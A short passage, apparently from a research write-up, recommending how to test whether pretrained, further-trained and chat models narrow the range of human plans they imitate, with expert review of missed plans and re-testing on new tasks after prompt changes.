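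Researchers should run the test on a pretrained model, a model trained further on human plans, and a chat assistant, since the narrowness may come mainly from post-training. They should also have experts look at the plans that each imitator misses or overproduces and rate them for harms that the score leaves out. If researchers change the prompt, they should repeat the test on new tasks, because a prompt adjusted until it covers one set of held-out plans may not cover the next.
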